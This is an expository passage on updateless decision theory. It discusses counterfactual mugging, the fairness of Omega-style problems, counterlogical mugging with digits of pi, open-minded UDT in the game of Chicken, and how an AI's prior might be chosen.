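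The commenter agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but would not want to rely on it in practice. A person who programs the first version of an AI probably makes decisions much as other humans and evolved species do, while a superintelligence deciding a thousand years later probably has more in common with other superintelligences. Demski was willing to drop the assumption if UDT still chose a reasonable successor without it, and thought it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalised.

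The 2025 theorem for the one-response-at-a-time version includes an assumption of the same kind, so it doesn't refute the commenter. Omega's game satisfies that assumption. An accurate Omega checks whether the agent would pay on tails, and it treats an agent that pays because of an old edit the same as one that decides on the spot. The counterexample is therefore a problem for the claim that UDT always tiles, but it gives UDT no reason to stop paying Omega.

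### Trusting one's prior

The commenter who gave the example of a god and apples doubted that the problem has much to do with learning. They saw working out what priors are and what they should contain as part of the general project of philosophy, and they were content for UDT to keep paying in the weekly game with one coin. Demski agreed that the problem is very close to philosophy.

This defence of updatelessness is coherent and hard to fault if someone finishes the philosophy before the agent starts. An agent that starts earlier needs some way to adopt later philosophical results, and adopting them would amount to changing its prior.

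The critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thinks no such change can make sense, because an agent has to trust its own prior. The critic cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein's result that if an agent rates possible beliefs by how well it expects to decide with them, it tends to rate its own highest. Demski answers that this result applies only to alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs, or her own beliefs next year, are more accurate than her current ones without knowing what they are.

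The standard way to express such trust is the *reflection principle*:

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

If Alice learns that Bob gives rain a probability of 0.9, she gives it 0.9 as well. The critic takes this as a point in favour of UDT, because Alice's prior already determines how she should use Bob's beliefs, so she never has to replace it. Demski replies that her prior would need to represent everything Bob might believe, and it may not be able to if his beliefs are at least as detailed as hers. Demski and colleagues encounter this problem in logical induction. At any moment the algorithm has assigned probabilities to finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements it has assigned probabilities to.

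If the lack of room were the only problem, updating would be just a substitute for UDT, and UDT would still be the ideal. Demski wants to question that ideal too. The critic insists that UDT departs from the best play in the agent's actual branch only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good, and that people who set up decision problems assume it is.

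### Is the game fair?

An agent that can't learn will do badly at nearly everything, but refusing to pay Omega loses money only if there is an Omega. This is a reason to keep the learnability requirement and excuse the refusal. In 2019, in the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy doubted that counterfactual mugging is a "fair" problem, which would be another reason to excuse the refusal.

A problem is fair in the usual sense, which Demski and colleagues take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, if success depends on the agent's rationality and not on its other features. A rule that punishes agents for walking east is fair because they can walk in another direction, but a rule that punishes them for being written in C++ is unfair. Policy fairness makes this idea precise. The honest Omega satisfies policy fairness because it treats any two agents that would pay on tails the same way, whatever their reasons.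 An Omega that rewarded only agents who paid out of updateless conviction would violate it.

However, the contrary Omega also passes, and so do lizards who judge an agent only by its conduct. No agent can do well against both the honest and the contrary Omega without knowing which it faces, so Kosoy must have a narrower standard in mind. The table compares three possible standards, and this comparison is not from the literature.

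| Standard of fairness | Fresh coin every week | One coin reused forever |
|---|---|---|
| Results depend only on the agent's policy | Met | Met |
| Results depend only on acts the agent really takes | Not met | Not met |
| An agent that starts in ignorance can learn to do well | Met, if it scores whole policies | Not met |

The middle standard looks too strict, since it excludes every predictor that responds to what an agent would do elsewhere, however well the agent knows how the predictor works. The last standard fits Kosoy's complaint that decision theorists ignore where an agent's model comes from. It expects agents to pay when Omega tosses the coin anew for each game, but excuses them for refusing when Omega reuses one toss, and also in Nesov's single game, where an ignorant agent has no chance to learn.

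Kosoy had another reason for caution about problems of this type. In the same thread, Kosoy recalled joking about a "predictor" that was one line of code that always refuses to cooperate, with a note claiming that it refuses only because it knows you will refuse too. No agent can get anything out of that program, even if it is called a predictor. The joke was about weak predictors, but it applies whenever an agent must take on trust a theory of how its opponent works.

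Demski accepted that some problems don't belong in the class of fair problems, but thought the case for being updateless about ordinary facts remained strong when the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and its prior is meaningful. The case is weaker for uncertainty about mathematics, but Demski didn't think this was a reason to abandon updateless principles altogether.

Unlearnability also excuses only an agent that doesn't know enough about the problem. Defending a fully informed updateful agent that refuses to pay after tails requires arguing that the heads branch no longer matters, and whether the problem is fair is irrelevant to that argument.

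### A digit of π in place of the coin

Demski's remark about mathematics applies to *counterlogical mugging*, the version of the game in which Omega uses a distant binary digit of π as the coin. A 0 counts as tails and a 1 as heads.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post based on a discussion with Demski, argues that the game is unfair when it uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because it is unclear what Omega is working out when it asks what the agent would have done. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads without any change to arithmetic, but a digit of π could not have been different without contradiction.

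The post considers an agent whose beliefs come from a universal inductor, a relative of the logical inductor that learns by conditioning on the facts it receives. After enough computation and enough earlier digits of π, the agent is confident about the distant digit before Omega arrives. Here Omega asks for $1 and offers $2. If the agent is 99% sure that the digit is 1, a policy of paying when shown a 0 is worth

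0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97.

If it is 99% sure that the digit is 0, the same policy is worth

0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.97.

The agent adopts the policy in the first case and rejects it in the second. It collects the reward when the digit is in its favour and refuses to pay when the digit is against it. When it sees a 0 that contradicts its own calculation, it can conclude that it is inside Omega's simulation, where paying costs no real money. The 99% figure is illustrative.

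To prevent this, Omega would have to do more than make the agent's calculation come out as 0 inside the simulation, because the inductor computes π in a huge number of ways. Some of its component programs use well-known methods, others work on encrypted numbers or estimate the digits by random sampling, and others report an error if they detect tampering. To falsify one digit consistently, Omega would have to falsify everything connected to it, and eventually all of mathematics.

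Omega could alter only the calculations that are easy to find. Suppose the true digit is 1, and two agents each pay only when the digit looks wrong to them. One computes π by an obscure method, which Omega misses. In the simulation, that agent still believes the digit is 1, so it pays and earns the real reward. The other uses an obvious method, which Omega alters, so it believes the digit is 0, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The agents differ only in how they do arithmetic, which should not affect the outcome in a fair problem.

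*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes this as tampering with the agent's prior. If someone simulates you believing that the moon is about to hit the earth, and rewards you according to what you do in that state, you probably can't control the result.

The argument is convincing for an agent strong enough to compute the digit. It is weaker for an agent that can't, because Omega can show such an agent a 0 and see what it does without having to falsify any calculations. The post acknowledges that an agent can handle sufficiently hard digits by choosing its policy early or by modifying itself, but calls this unprincipled.

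#### What the agent can safely look at

The post also weakens the self-modification argument with an example. The agent will face a mugging with the same $1 and $2 stakes, decided by a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Beforehand, it may look at an auxiliary bit that matches the random bit 75% of the time.

An agent that always pays averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks, and pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1, averages

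0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking is therefore worth 12.5 cents, as long as Omega keeps the auxiliary bit fixed when it considers how the random bit might have turned out. If Omega lets the auxiliary bit vary too, the agent should choose its policy before looking. The post proves that information Omega holds fixed never has negative value, and concludes that an agent should update on all of it before choosing a policy. An early self has no reason to forbid these updates. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't quite cover logical induction.

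On this account, an agent that pays for a lost digit does so to influence the calculation that Omega actually carries out, so it need not care about a mathematically impossible world.

### Learning about logic and not about physics

The commenter who compared updatelessness to avoiding traps thinks no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless. The proposed compromise is for the agent to rely on its prior about physics and learn about logic.

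Traps are a reason to draw the line there. A physical experiment can ruin the agent permanently, so a careful agent has to use its prior to decide which experiments to risk. Running a calculation normally has no important side effects, so an agent with enough computing power can learn how calculations behave by trial and error, comparing each answer with what it expected.

Beliefs about logic also make a poor prior. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation. What it would have committed to at that stage is therefore arbitrary. Unlike the commenter, they hope to treat both kinds of uncertainty the same way, with an agent that acts as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is to its advantage.

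Under the commenter's proposal, an agent that has stopped paying when Omega reuses a digit of π could still pay if Omega used a new digit each time. But the prior about physics would still include the lizards, so an agent that relied on it permanently would keep obeying them. The proposal therefore removes the conflict only for mathematics. A supporter can answer that an agent that is cautious about traps has no alternative.

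The boundary between physical and logical facts may cause trouble. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a computer program that turns a starting number into heads or tails. If the agent doesn't know the starting number, the result is partly a physical fact. If Omega tells the agent the number but the program takes a year to run, the result is a purely logical fact. The agent would keep paying in the first case and eventually stop in the second, even though the stakes and initial odds are the same.

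### Changing the prior on reflection

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (who signs as SMK) write mainly about possibilities that an agent has never thought of. When their *open-minded* agent discovers a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy still available according to that revised prior. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan.

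The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice faces a predictor who predicts her policy and then moves first. She loses 10 if both dare, 1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares and the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to dare whatever happens, so Alice plans to always dare. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and dare regardless of her policy.

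Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability of p. With that prior, always daring was worth −10p before the game, and swerving in response to a dare was worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 0.1. If she settles on one half, her old plan of always daring was worth −5, and revising her prior saves her 4 on average.

At p = 0.05, Alice keeps to the plan. Only a crazy predictor would dare against someone who always dares, so she now knows that she is about to crash, and she still accepts a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 1. She is like an agent who pays Omega after tails. Open-mindedness lets her change the prior, but she remains updateless about what she has seen.

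A normal predictor can take advantage of this by daring on purpose. If Alice's revised p is one half, she thinks the predictor may be crazy and swerves, losing 1 to an opponent that would have swerved against a closed-minded driver. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that an agent can't always both resist this trick and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer to follow that policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

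The same thing could happen in Omega's game. Suppose an agent has thought only of the honest Omega, and so intends to pay. Someone then mentions the contrary Omega, and the agent decides that the two deserved equal weight all along. Equal weights make refusing slightly better than paying, so the agent refuses, even though it has observed nothing new about Omega.

The answer depends on how the agent sets the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the relative odds of the old hypotheses the same, but it doesn't specify how much probability the new one should get. Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Macé, Clifton and Kollin leave the choice of principles open, so the problem that the commenter wanted philosophy to settle remains unsettled.

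They also have not shown that an open-minded agent would stay open-minded. They suggest it would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. The last condition is easy to meet, because a predictor may find a fixed policy easier to simulate.

### Finding out which prior is ours

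Demski extends open-mindedness to uncertainty about the prior itself, using a thought experiment about AI. In it, people have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a working UDT agent that uses it, but they still have to choose the agent's prior. The critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* wants to use exactly the human prior, because a broader one would sacrifice value to worlds that humans don't believe in, and one that contained too much knowledge might refuse trades that humans would endorse.

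But nobody can write down the human prior. Suppose researchers have narrowed it to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and only the AI will be able to tell which is right. Suppose also that P₂ is so bad that a UDT agent giving each candidate a probability of one half will cause a catastrophe by human standards if P₁ is right. The critic concedes that the AI should update on which candidate is right.

Demski then applies this to people, who are also still finding out which prior to use and so shouldn't simply follow UDT with their current one. Demski prefers to call this uncertainty about which beliefs we endorse, because calling it uncertainty about which beliefs we have seems subtly wrong.

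One commenter objected that even this update isn't safe, because an environment can penalize agents for updating on which beliefs they endorse. An Omega could ask for $100 if the human prior turned out to be P₁, and give $10,000 if it turned out to be P₂, but only to agents who would have paid under P₁. An AI that had updated on P₁ would refuse to pay, so, judged beforehand, it would do worse on average. The commenter concluded that no fully general solution exists, and would rather study the particular priors and environments that humans have. Demski is willing to assume there are no such Omegas to get clean results, as long as the theory still behaves fairly sensibly when one appears.

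That seems a reasonable compromise for a designer, who has to choose something and has more reason to worry about a bad prior than about an Omega interested in priors. It also means the thought experiment supports updating on one particular question. The experiment doesn't show that an agent should update on a coin, and Demski presents it only as evidence that some condition separates the two cases.

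### Facts about agents and standards for decisions

More research could in principle settle some of these disputes, but others would remain even among people who agreed on every fact about Omega and the agent.

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Under what conditions does UDT leave itself unchanged? | Fact, for theorems to settle |
| Does an early edit have the same correlations as the later act it forces? | Fact, which may vary between agents |
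| Can Omega determine what an agent would do if a digit of π were different? | Fact about the agent's program, once someone defines the question |
| Can an agent's prior hold all the beliefs it may come to have? | Fact about its computing resources |
| Does failure at an unlearnable problem count against an agent? | Standard |
| Does the heads branch still matter after tails? | Standard |

The self-modification argument combines a factual claim with a normative one. Before the coin toss, an updateful agent would pay to modify itself so that it pays when asked. This makes an unmodified agent's refusal after the toss a mistake only if a good decision has to agree with an earlier plan.

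Demski's idea of a "correct" prior is also partly about facts and partly about standards. A strict subjectivist holds that no coin is really fair, since it lands one way or the other and the even odds only describe someone's ignorance. Demski instead regards a coin as fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that settles near half heads and has no other pattern that Demski could exploit. Whether the sequence has those properties is a matter of fact, but whether an agent ought to prefer a prior that matches it is a question about standards, which the subjectivist can decline to answer.

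The dispute over puppies and rainbows in the thread under *Geometric UDT* is similar. Demski compared wanting a guarantee about one's true values to a frequentist statistician's search for methods that work whatever the true quantity is.

Demski claimed at one point that the bargained policy is better by the true values, whichever they are. That is true only compared with the updateful fallback, and only if the bargain finds a gain for every hypothesis. With nosy hypotheses, ordinary UDT has a higher average than the bargained policy but achieves nothing if puppies are the true value. Two people who agree on all the numbers will still choose differently if one wants the higher average and the other can't accept that risk.
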